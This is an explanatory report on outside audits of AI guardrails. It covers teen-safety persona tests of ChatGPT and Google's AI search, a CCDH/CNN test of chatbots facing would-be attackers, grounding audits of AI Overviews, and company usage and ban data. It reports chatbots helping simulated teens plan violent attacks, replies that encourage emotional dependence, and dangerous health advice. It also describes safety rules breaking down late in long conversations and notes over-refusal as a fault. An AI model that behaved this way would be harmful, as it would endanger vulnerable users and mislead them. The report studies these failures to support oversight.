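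The result on age is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing a lift from a parent. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies referred to this and even gave the right age, but no account moved to the teen version.

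A parent who saw such a reply could reasonably think the teen protections were on. OpenAI also uses the age of the account and patterns of use to estimate age, so a real 13-year-old's account might switch to the teen protections after a month. The test also didn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for children, which would probably happen more if OpenAI made it more sensitive. Still, if a user states their age and the system doesn't act on it within a week, many teenagers who sign up with a false birth date may go without the protections for at least a week.

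### What held up

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play in the tests, before and after the launch. It generally didn't give out methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the crisis services it named were current. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to set a minimum calorie count, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Study mode generally worked as a tutor for students who chose to stay in it.

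ChatGPT handled violent role-play less consistently. It sometimes refused to play a scene and then played it in the next sentence, although OpenAI's specification for users under 18 rules out first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic.

The promise about feelings seems to have made little difference. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, attachment and growing up on two accounts, and the replies before and after the launch were mostly equivalent. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and, when a tester mentioned friends who worried about how much time the teenager spent with it, replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Some of the institute's other examples are weaker, such as its objection to phrases like "I understand", which are conventional politeness and would be hard to remove without making replies to a distressed teenager sound cold.

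### How much the objections weaken the study

Because the two rounds of testing came one after the other, a change to OpenAI's underlying model between July and September could explain the differences instead of the new mode, as the institute acknowledges. That possibility weakens the claim that ChatGPT for Teens made crisis referrals worse. It doesn't change how the product performed in September, which is what a parent choosing it that month needed to know.

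The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with each other. This hardly matters for checking whether a reply names a hotline, but it matters more for judging whether a reply is too friendly, since two raters could easily differ on that.

Funding could also bias the results. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it tests, and KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media. This evidently didn't soften the findings on OpenAI much, though one would expect it to. An advocacy group also has a reason to publish alarming results, which attract attention. The best protection against both kinds of bias is a method that others can repeat.

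OpenAI's complaint about linking times applies only to the alerts, not to the missing hotlines, the finished homework or the 13-year-olds on adult accounts. OpenAI also said more generally that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice, but it could support that claim much better by publishing how many alerts it sends and how quickly.

### Child accounts on Google Search

Earlier in 2026, the institute had tested two AI features in Google Search. AI Overview is the summary that appears above many search results, and AI Mode works more like a chatbot. Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, testers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's explicit-content filter switched on. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* covers 2,624 interactions in seven test plans, on subjects including mental health, homework, bias and faked images. Both features got the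 lowest rating.

The institute judged that 214 of the mental-health prompts sent to each feature called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overview gave one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%. The table breaks down some of these results.

| Topic | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
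| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

AI Mode passed the 95% threshold on suicidal thoughts. The institute still failed Google's AI search as a whole on that Red Line because of AI Overview, which appears automatically, so a child is more likely to see it.

In some replies, AI Overview treated vomiting after meals as normal and responded warmly when a tester on a child's account mentioned smoking cannabis. Both features sometimes gave the number of an eating-disorder helpline that closed in 2023. They handled romantic approaches much better, reliably turning them down and pointing lonely users towards other people. The institute found no meaningful difference between the replies to the 11-year-old and the 15-year-old.

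Google rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe for kids* (McNeal, 2026), the company called the prompts "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people use Search. It said it couldn't reproduce many of the replies. It also defended showing only links for some queries, saying its AI features are meant to answer only when the system is confident.

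The charge of ambiguity is fair for some prompts. "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore" could be a sign of suicidal thoughts or just a bad day. But AI Overview also missed 29% of the explicit statements. The comparison between AI Overview and AI Mode is even harder to dismiss as contrived, since both are Google features and went through the same test plan. AI Mode recognised many more crises, probably in part because it keeps track of earlier messages.

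Google's difficulty in reproducing the replies is weak evidence that they were unusual, because the same search can produce different replies and Google had told the institute before publication that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The point about links is stronger, because a fixed box with a working hotline is safer for a child in crisis than a paragraph written by a model, and Google already shows such a box for some searches. The institute agrees, but found that the same kind of disclosure could bring up a hotline, a list of links that included forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts, or nothing.

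Google also pointed out that parents can turn Search off, but this is a drastic remedy for a child who needs Search for school. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* notes that families and schools have no dedicated control that removes the AI answers and keeps the ordinary results.

During the tests, Google flagged and removed many of the institute's accounts. The removals are a good sign for Google's enforcement, because the accounts were full of worrying searches, but they also make it harder to test products without the company's help. Google offers evaluators a test environment, but they have to trust that it behaves like the product children use.

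### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

Between November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN compared ten chatbots by putting 18 scenarios to them, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Using accounts in the United States and Ireland, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence. The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

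The results, published on 11 March 2026, cover more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots typically helped: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI and Replika. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to dissuade the user.

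With about 70 responses for each product, the margin of error is up to 12 percentage points either way, and wider if a chatbot tends to respond the same way to every question in a scenario. The test can therefore distinguish a product that nearly always helped from one that mostly refused, but it can't rank products with similar scores. A gap as large as the one between nearly always helping and mostly refusing is also evidence against the claim that no chatbot could do better.

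CCDH concluded that the safeguards exist and that most companies choose not to use them. Claude's result supports the first part. The second is harder to support, because the headline results don't show how often Claude refused harmless questions, such as those from a pupil writing about a school shooting for a history class. They also don't show how much the chatbots' help added, and some of it, such as a map of a school campus, may be easy to find elsewhere. Even so, a chatbot that provides the map after a boy has hinted at violence has failed to recognise a warning sign.

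According to NDTV, the researchers doubted whether Claude would do as well if they tested it again, because Anthropic had since dropped its safety pledge. That pledge was about pausing development, so dropping it is weak evidence of how Claude answers a teenager. GAO's covert test a few months later is more relevant. Its investigators got usable information from Claude, but they had up to 12 hours and kept changing their approach, and a product that discourages an impulsive boy can still fail against an adult who is that persistent.

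### What chosen prompts can prove

Google and OpenAI both object that these tests don't reflect ordinary use. Part of that objection is correct. The number of teenagers a product fails in a week depends on two quantities:

failures = crisis conversations × share that the product handles badly

Persona tests estimate how often a product fails in a certain kind of conversation, but outsiders can't count how many of those conversations take place. If ChatGPT gives no crisis resource in 26% of the cases that need one, that means 26 failures among 100 such conversations and 26,000 among 100,000. Testers also shouldn't present 26% as the chance that a teenager's chat goes wrong, because most chats don't involve a crisis.

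However, the second quantity is what matters for a teenager in crisis. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* compares the institute's work to crash testing. A crash test doesn't measure how often people crash, and nobody rejects it on the grounds that most journeys end safely.

The test results apply to real use only if the prompts resemble what users write. They may be more explicit than teenagers' own messages, or less. The institute's Google results allow a partial check, because they separate explicit suicidal statements from indirect ones. AI Overview responded properly to 71% of explicit statements and 50% of indirect ones, so its rate for any mix of the two would fall between those figures, well below 95%. To argue that the product does much better in practice, Google would have to show that most real disclosures are of a kind the testers left out, such as direct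 requests for help. That is possible, and Google has the search records to check it.

A more awkward problem is that testers don't use their accounts the way ordinary users do. One of the institute's ChatGPT accounts sent 990 prompts about 13 mental-health conditions in a few weeks, with the memory feature on. Real teenagers don't use ChatGPT this way, and what it had stored from earlier chats may have changed its later replies. Running each persona on its own account would avoid this, but it takes more work and creates more accounts for the company to detect.

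Whether a test can refute a promise also depends on the promise's wording. If a company claims that its app alerts parents whenever a teenager mentions suicide, one documented failure disproves the claim. OpenAI promises alerts in limited situations and warns that they may not identify every concern, so a single missing alert doesn't contradict that promise. Testing it means measuring how often alerts fail, which requires many accounts that have been linked for long enough.

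Some of the missing figures can come only from OpenAI. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send an alert when it should have. OpenAI could answer the first two questions from its own records. To answer the third, it would have to search for crises among the conversations its filters had not flagged.

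## Audits of AI answers in search

The child-account tests of Google Search checked whether an answer told a young person in danger where to get help. Most people who search just want information, and for them the main guardrail is grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved pages. Outsiders can audit grounding more easily than most guardrails because Google shows the answer with links to its sources.

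Auditors can check whether an AI answer appears at all, whether the cited pages support its claims, and whether those claims are true. The last two are easy to confuse, but an answer can repeat a bad cleaning tip from a page it cites, and a warning about chlorine gas can be true even if no cited page mentions it.

### When an answer appears

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States over 40 days from 13 March 2026. Their program entered each one into Google from a browser with no search history. It made 55,393 searches in 19 categories, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%.

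The form of the search made a large difference. Google answered 64.7% of questions with an overview, but only 9.5% of other searches. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of searches beginning with "how" and 3.4% of two-word searches. Sports made up half of the sample, and many trending searches are short, so the overall rate of 13.7% is a poor guide to how often overviews appear when someone types out a worry in full. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions, averaging 44 words, in September 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them.

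Political searches produced an overview in 7.5% of cases, and searches about law and government in 9.6%. Xu and colleagues consider this consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive subjects. But the evidence for deliberate suppression is fairly weak, because the rate was 9.8% for sports and 3.5% for beauty and fashion, which aren't sensitive subjects. The comparison also doesn't separate questions from keyword searches, and political searches may get fewer overviews partly because many are just a politician's name. A better test would pair political and non-political searches of the same length and form.

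### From an answer to a verdict

To check the answers, Xu and colleagues first had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into **atomic claims**, which each state one fact and make sense without the surrounding text. For example, a sentence giving the dates, city and venues of the 2026 American football draft became one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues.

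The researchers could check 7,491 overviews, which yielded 98,020 claims. The same model then compared each claim with all the text the program could read from the pages the overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
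| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A direct contradiction | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the headline figure of 11.0%. "Omitted" means that the overview made a claim the researchers couldn't find in any of the cited pages, not that the overview left something out.

One of the claims was "Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon." In the cited pages, the judge found a statement that the spacecraft would not "even go into lunar orbit" but would loop around the Moon. It therefore labelled the claim "incorrect", although the part about the crew was right. If another cited page had described the flight as an orbit, the label would have been "ambiguous", and if no page had mentioned the flight path, it would have been "omitted". Someone who read only the overview would have seen the same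 unhedged sentence in all three cases.

In the median overview, the cited pages supported 93% of the claims. But 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, and more than half of the claims were unsupported in 2.7% of overviews.

### How far to trust the 11%

Human reviewers checked both steps. In a random sample of 100 overviews, they found fault with 24 of the 1,379 claims the model had extracted. The model had also missed 273 facts, about one in six. For the second step, the reviewers examined 20 verdicts for each of the five labels and agreed with 98 of the 100.

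One of the two mistakes was a "clear" verdict that should have been less favourable. If one in 20 "clear" verdicts were too favourable, about 4,100 claims would have a better label than they deserved, though some of them might still pass with a "vague" verdict. A sample of 20 is too small to establish the actual rate.

The failure rate looks too high partly because the program didn't read social media and video pages, which made up 14.2% of the citations. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every "incorrect" or "omitted" claim in the overviews that cited them. That assumption is too generous for the "incorrect" claims, because a readable page contradicts each of them and a supporting video would only change the label to "ambiguous". Applying the assumption only to the "omitted" claims gives a rate of about 6.7%.

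Live information also caused false failures. An overview might give the correct temperature at noon, but the weather page could show a different one by the time the program read it. Mainly for this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category passed.

The method could also hide serious errors, because the researchers told the model to extract only verifiable facts and to leave out advice and recommendations. Advice is often the most important part of an answer to a health search, but if an overview advised patients to avoid a certain food, that sentence might never have reached the judge.

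### Why good sources did not ensure faithful answers

The overviews generally cited respectable websites. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, their sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same first page. The overviews' sources also scored higher on two other measures based on ratings, but there was no clear difference on a measure based on links between news sites.

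Source credibility had almost no relationship with whether the cited pages supported the claims, with a correlation of about 0.045. The two can differ because the credibility score rates a whole website or a section of it, while support depends on the wording of a particular page. Google can attach an excellent newspaper article to a sentence that the article doesn't support. The model may have added a detail from its training or attributed one person's age to another, and citing a better newspaper would prevent neither mistake.

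On average, about 30% of the websites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of Google's results for the same search. A user who scrolled down to check the answer might not find the pages cited in support of it.

### When support and truth come apart

Oumi, a start-up that makes software for checking AI-generated claims, used factual questions with known answers to test whether overviews were correct and, separately, whether their sources supported them. Of the overviews powered by Gemini 3, Google's model at the time, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported, meaning that the cited pages supported every claim.

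Oumi's standard for support is strict enough that an overview could answer the question correctly and still fail because of an extra detail nobody had asked for. Oumi checked only the main answer for truth, so it's unclear how many of those details were false. Gemini 3 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2 but did worse on support, so a company that tracked only one of these measures could misjudge an update. Google called the test flawed and said it didn't reflect what people search for, according to TechSpot. Oumi also has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking.

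Agnoli and colleagues found even weaker support for health answers. They used Oumi's classifier, which judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. People who reviewed 100 statements found the classifier too strict. It recognised only 76.1% of the supported statements, although it correctly rejected 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

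(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 56.7%.

With so few human checks, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 69%. Even 69% is far below the 89% of claims that passed in the trending-search audit, but the health questions were longer and harder, and the two audits used different judges and rules. Agnoli and colleagues used the stricter rule, accepting support only from the pages attached to a particular statement, as a user does when clicking the link beside a sentence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

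One of the health questions came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. A doctor would have to judge whether the advice itself was bad.

To make that kind of judgement, Agnoli and colleagues used criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing information, not false statements, and the criteria had been written for somewhat longer answers. More worryingly, of the 2,065 overviews for which doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful content to avoid, 22.2% included some of it.

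GPT-4.1 applied the doctors' criteria. It agreed with doctors slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but that comparison covered only criteria shared by many questions. The 22.2% figure comes from question-specific criteria, so it warrants more caution.

An overview's accuracy was not measurably related to how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may rely mostly on its training, or the system may write an answer first and find links afterwards. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a patient can infer very little from the presence of links about whether the advice is right.

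### The Guardian's health investigation

In January 2026, reporters asked health experts and charities to assess individual answers. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes a Google AI overview that told people with pancreatic cancer not to eat high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists normally advise the reverse and warned that following the overview could make patients more likely to die. Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

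Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports Google's reply that the vast majority of its overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it quotes from web pages above its results. The point about screenshots is reasonable, because missing text could change an answer's meaning, but the comparison with snippets is less helpful without an error rate for either.

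Gregory (2026) reports in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google later removed some of the health answers. The Guardian's examples included wrong information about liver function tests that could mislead people with serious liver disease. The removals suggest that Google no longer thought those answers were worth showing, though they don't amount to an admission that the answers were false. The removals evidently didn't extend to health in general, since overviews appeared for nearly every health question in the September audit.

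A bad answer can be hard to reproduce. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that the same search produced different summaries that drew on different sources. Xu and colleagues found that when a search produced an overview on two different dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. Investigators should therefore save the whole page, including the links, and record the time.

Google had said that AI Overviews would tell people when it was important to seek expert advice or verify the information, according to Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. In a February follow-up, the Guardian found no such disclaimer where users first saw medical advice. Google did not deny this, or that the disclaimers appeared below the overviews in a smaller, lighter font, according to the Irish Examiner's article of the same title.

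In the September audit, overviews were much better at advising people to see a doctor than at warning them that an answer may be wrong. They referred people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency questions. That advice is valuable, but for someone reading about diet or a test result, it doesn't replace a warning that the answer itself may be mistaken.

### News answers from four assistants

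The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a project by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

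The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% therefore includes responses without major inaccuracies. The 20% matters more to someone who wants to know what happened, though a wrong attribution can also mislead a reader about who made a claim.

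76% of Gemini's responses had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a similar number of responses, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure doesn't describe any of the four products particularly well.

The journalists could notice missing context that an automated judge might overlook. They also worked for organisations that want AI companies to credit their reporting, which may have made them stricter about attribution. BBC/EBU report some improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution against comparing the two studies' results directly. The study is a year old, and the companies have since released new models.

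### Error rates and dangerous mistakes

In the trending-search audit, health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, 94.8%, yet the Guardian's investigation found dangerous health answers. Both findings can be right, because the audit included only 74 health overviews and left out advice, and a claim could count as supported by accurately repeating a bad page.

Xu and colleagues chose their searches by a fixed rule, so they could calculate a failure rate for trending searches, but they had to rely on a model's judgement to assess 98,020 claims. The Guardian's experts could recognise advice that might kill a patient, but reporters had selected the answers, so the results don't show how common such advice is.

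A study could combine the two methods by drawing health searches at random, saving the complete answers and having doctors grade them. If about 5% of answers contained a serious error, roughly 460 answers would be enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one doctor only about 76 hours. Errors that occur once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear in the sample, so it would still make sense for experts to look for them in likely places.

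### The cost of showing no answer

Unlike most chatbots, a search engine can withhold an AI answer and still show ordinary results. Google says it does this for sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving or dangerous topics, but Xu and colleagues note that Google doesn't publish its criteria. If no AI answer appears, the user can't tell whether Google suppressed it for safety, lacked confidence in it or never intended to show one.

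There are good arguments for withholding more answers. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, found that overviews sometimes reinforce conspiracy claims in the search terms, and called for stronger guardrails. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to hide overviews, or refer people to a doctor, when a health question is too complex or risky.

The effect of suppressing overviews depends on what the user sees instead. In the trending-search audit, 41.4% of first-page links led to social media, video and similar sites, compared with 14.2% of the links in overviews. In the health audit, the top five ordinary results came from slightly better sources than the overviews did. Suppression could therefore improve the sources users see in health searches but worsen them in trending searches.

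Hiding overviews can also remove good answers. Of the 413 emergency questions, about 392 produced an overview that referred the person to care with suitable urgency. Hiding all the overviews for these questions would have prevented 21 failures but also removed those referrals. A fixed message telling the person to call an ambulance could replace the referrals, but only if the system recognised the emergency.

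The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union list refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a fault in itself. Asking where to vote is harmless, but a filter that suppresses all political topics would block the answer. An audit of suppression should therefore include such questions and count how many no longer get a correct answer, as over-refusal tests do for chatbots.

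## What usage data and incidents show

Outsiders can check the replies they get themselves, but they can't see other people's conversations. Companies can, and they publish some information about them, mostly estimates of how many users are in distress, counts of banned accounts and descriptions of misuse. A few failures also become public through courts, reporters or customers.

### How many people show signs of crisis

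The fullest figures on real conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote guides describing signs of distress and good and bad replies to them, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. It then estimated how many users and messages showed those signs. The last column of the table multiplies OpenAI's rates by 800 million weekly users, the figure used in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

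| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses. The same person can appear in more than one row, and people who hide their state of mind are not counted. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already ill may turn to it for company or advice.

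As with an LLM judge, a detector's small errors can greatly change the estimate when rates are this low. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 70% of the people it should. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.20%, or 1.6 million people, but if it wrongly flags 0.1%, the true share is about 0.07%, or 570,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but doesn't publish the detector's error rates.

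OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new rates but put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

### How often the replies met OpenAI's standard

OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. The October 2025 figures concern an update to GPT-5, the default model at the time. The first two results columns compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with the older GPT-4o.

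| Topic | Fall in substandard replies in real traffic | Replies that met the standard in hard automated tests | Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 92%, up from 27% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 91%, up from 77% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 97%, up from 50% | 42% |

The real-traffic column matters most to users, but it doesn't give the failure rate before the fall. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning got one important reply a week, that would mean 42,000 substandard replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. OpenAI must have estimated the rate to calculate the fall, so it could publish that estimate too.

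The automated tests have a baseline, but OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate on suicide doesn't measure how often replies fail in everyday use. A reply also counts as a failure if it doesn't fully comply with the guides, so failures could range from a clumsy omission to dangerous encouragement.

OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but a model can learn to satisfy a guide without helping people as much as the score suggests. The clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 replies are a partial check on that. They showed clear improvement, though pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

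### What a count of bans includes

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the following six months (Anthropic, 2025). The total then rose to 1.45 million (Anthropic, 2026). The latest figures, from an update Anthropic published in July 2026, are 11.4 million accounts banned in half a year and only 42,000 bans overturned on appeal, as reported in Chinese by ASI 启示录 in *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*.

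| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period. More people may have abused Claude, Anthropic may have become better at catching them, or a few spammers may have opened thousands of accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, but by January 2026 the description also covered breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Banning someone for living in an unsupported country has no bearing on how well Claude's guardrails work.

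The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of all bans were wrong. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some of them won't. The higher success rate of appeals in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully.

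European law requires OpenAI to count its enforcement actions too, but its counting method makes the totals hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company may take several actions over one piece of content and counts each separately. OpenAI also records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so its suspension count is not directly comparable with Anthropic's count of banned accounts.

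### Reports of child sexual exploitation

OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, according to its *Report on Child Safety Reporting*. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, and it files supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case, so these totals aren't counts of offenders or of separate images.

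Such counts depend on the detection method, as Anthropic's figures illustrate. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic described only hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For the second, it had added classifiers, which can recognise images that nobody has catalogued. Better detection therefore probably explains at least part of the eightfold rise, and treating the rise as proof that Claude had become more dangerous would penalise Anthropic for improving its detection.

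A better detector can also reduce the number of flags, even if what users upload doesn't change. OpenAI's new image classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% in the company's early internal tests while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

### Estimating what the company missed

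Published counts of banned accounts can't show which company catches a larger share of abusive accounts, because they leave out the ones each company missed. Suppose one company bans 90,000 of the 100,000 abusive accounts on its service, while another bans 900,000 of 3 million. The second bans ten times as many accounts but catches only 30% of the abusive ones, compared with 90% for the first.

A company could estimate the rest by drawing accounts at random from those it did not ban. Suppose it has 100 million accounts and has banned 1 million, of which 950,000 had broken the rules. Staff then check 10,000 of the other 99 million and find 20 that they should have banned. That is 0.2%, which suggests about 198,000 missed accounts. The share caught is

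950,000 ÷ (950,000 + 198,000) ≈ 83%.

With only 20 misses in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from 76% to 89%. That range is still far more informative than a count of bans. At half an hour per account, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people, which a large company can afford.

A random sample may miss rare and terrible uses, so the company can take more of its sample from accounts that its filters rated slightly suspicious, then correct its estimate for the oversampling. Suppose staff check 5,000 of the 990,000 most suspicious accounts and find 50 abusive ones, which suggests that the filters missed 9,900 abusive accounts in that group. Staff also check 5,000 of the other 98 million accounts and find no abuse. Dividing 3 by the number of accounts checked gives an upper limit of 0.06%, so about 59,000 of those 98 million could still be abusive.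 Most of the uncertainty is therefore about accounts that the filters did not rate as suspicious.

Their conversations are also the ones the company has the least justification for reading. A random sample would include people asking about a lump, a debt or a failing marriage, and nearly all of the people in it would have done nothing wrong. Removing names protects them only partly, since a long conversation may mention a job, a town and an illness that together identify the writer. A language model could screen the sample first and pass only doubtful cases to staff, but staff would then never see the failures the model missed.

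Companies already accept some of this loss of privacy for conversations they have flagged. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that may notify a friend or relative after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Random checks differ because the user has neither opted in nor shown any sign of danger. Reading a small sample under strict rules and then deleting it seems defensible as a way to find out whether a safeguard for millions of people works. Reading more conversations than necessary for the estimate would be much harder to defend.

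### When a conversation reaches the police

Conversations can reach the police in several ways. Reports of child sexual exploitation go to the national center, which reviews them and passes them on. Police can also ask a company for a user's data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data (such as account details), 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. The figures for the previous six months were 224, 75 and 10, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests.

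A company can also contact the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says that repeated attempts to get abusive material involving children could lead to a closed account and a report to law enforcement. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with authorities where appropriate.

Neither company's transparency page gives the number of these voluntary reports, or of cases in which staff considered making one but decided not to. These decisions are among the hardest that trust-and-safety staff make. A banned user may still intend harm and can open an account with a competitor, but a mistaken report may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or having a breakdown. Publishing the number of cases considered, the number reported and the broad categories of reasons would let outsiders see each company's threshold for reporting without identifying anyone.

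### A failure late in a long conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports the lawsuit's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did.

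Because that number counts mentions of suicide, it would include any reply that urged someone to call a suicide helpline. The case therefore depends on what the replies said and what effect they had. OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement on the mental-health lawsuits against it, arguing that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A California court has since coordinated some of the cases into one proceeding.

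OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. It also said that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low. The statement confirms that both the model's trained behaviour and the filter behind it could fail, though it doesn't settle what happened to Adam Raine. A tester who sent one message and saw a helpline number would have missed the first problem.

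In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it announced further training and **safety summaries**, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others.

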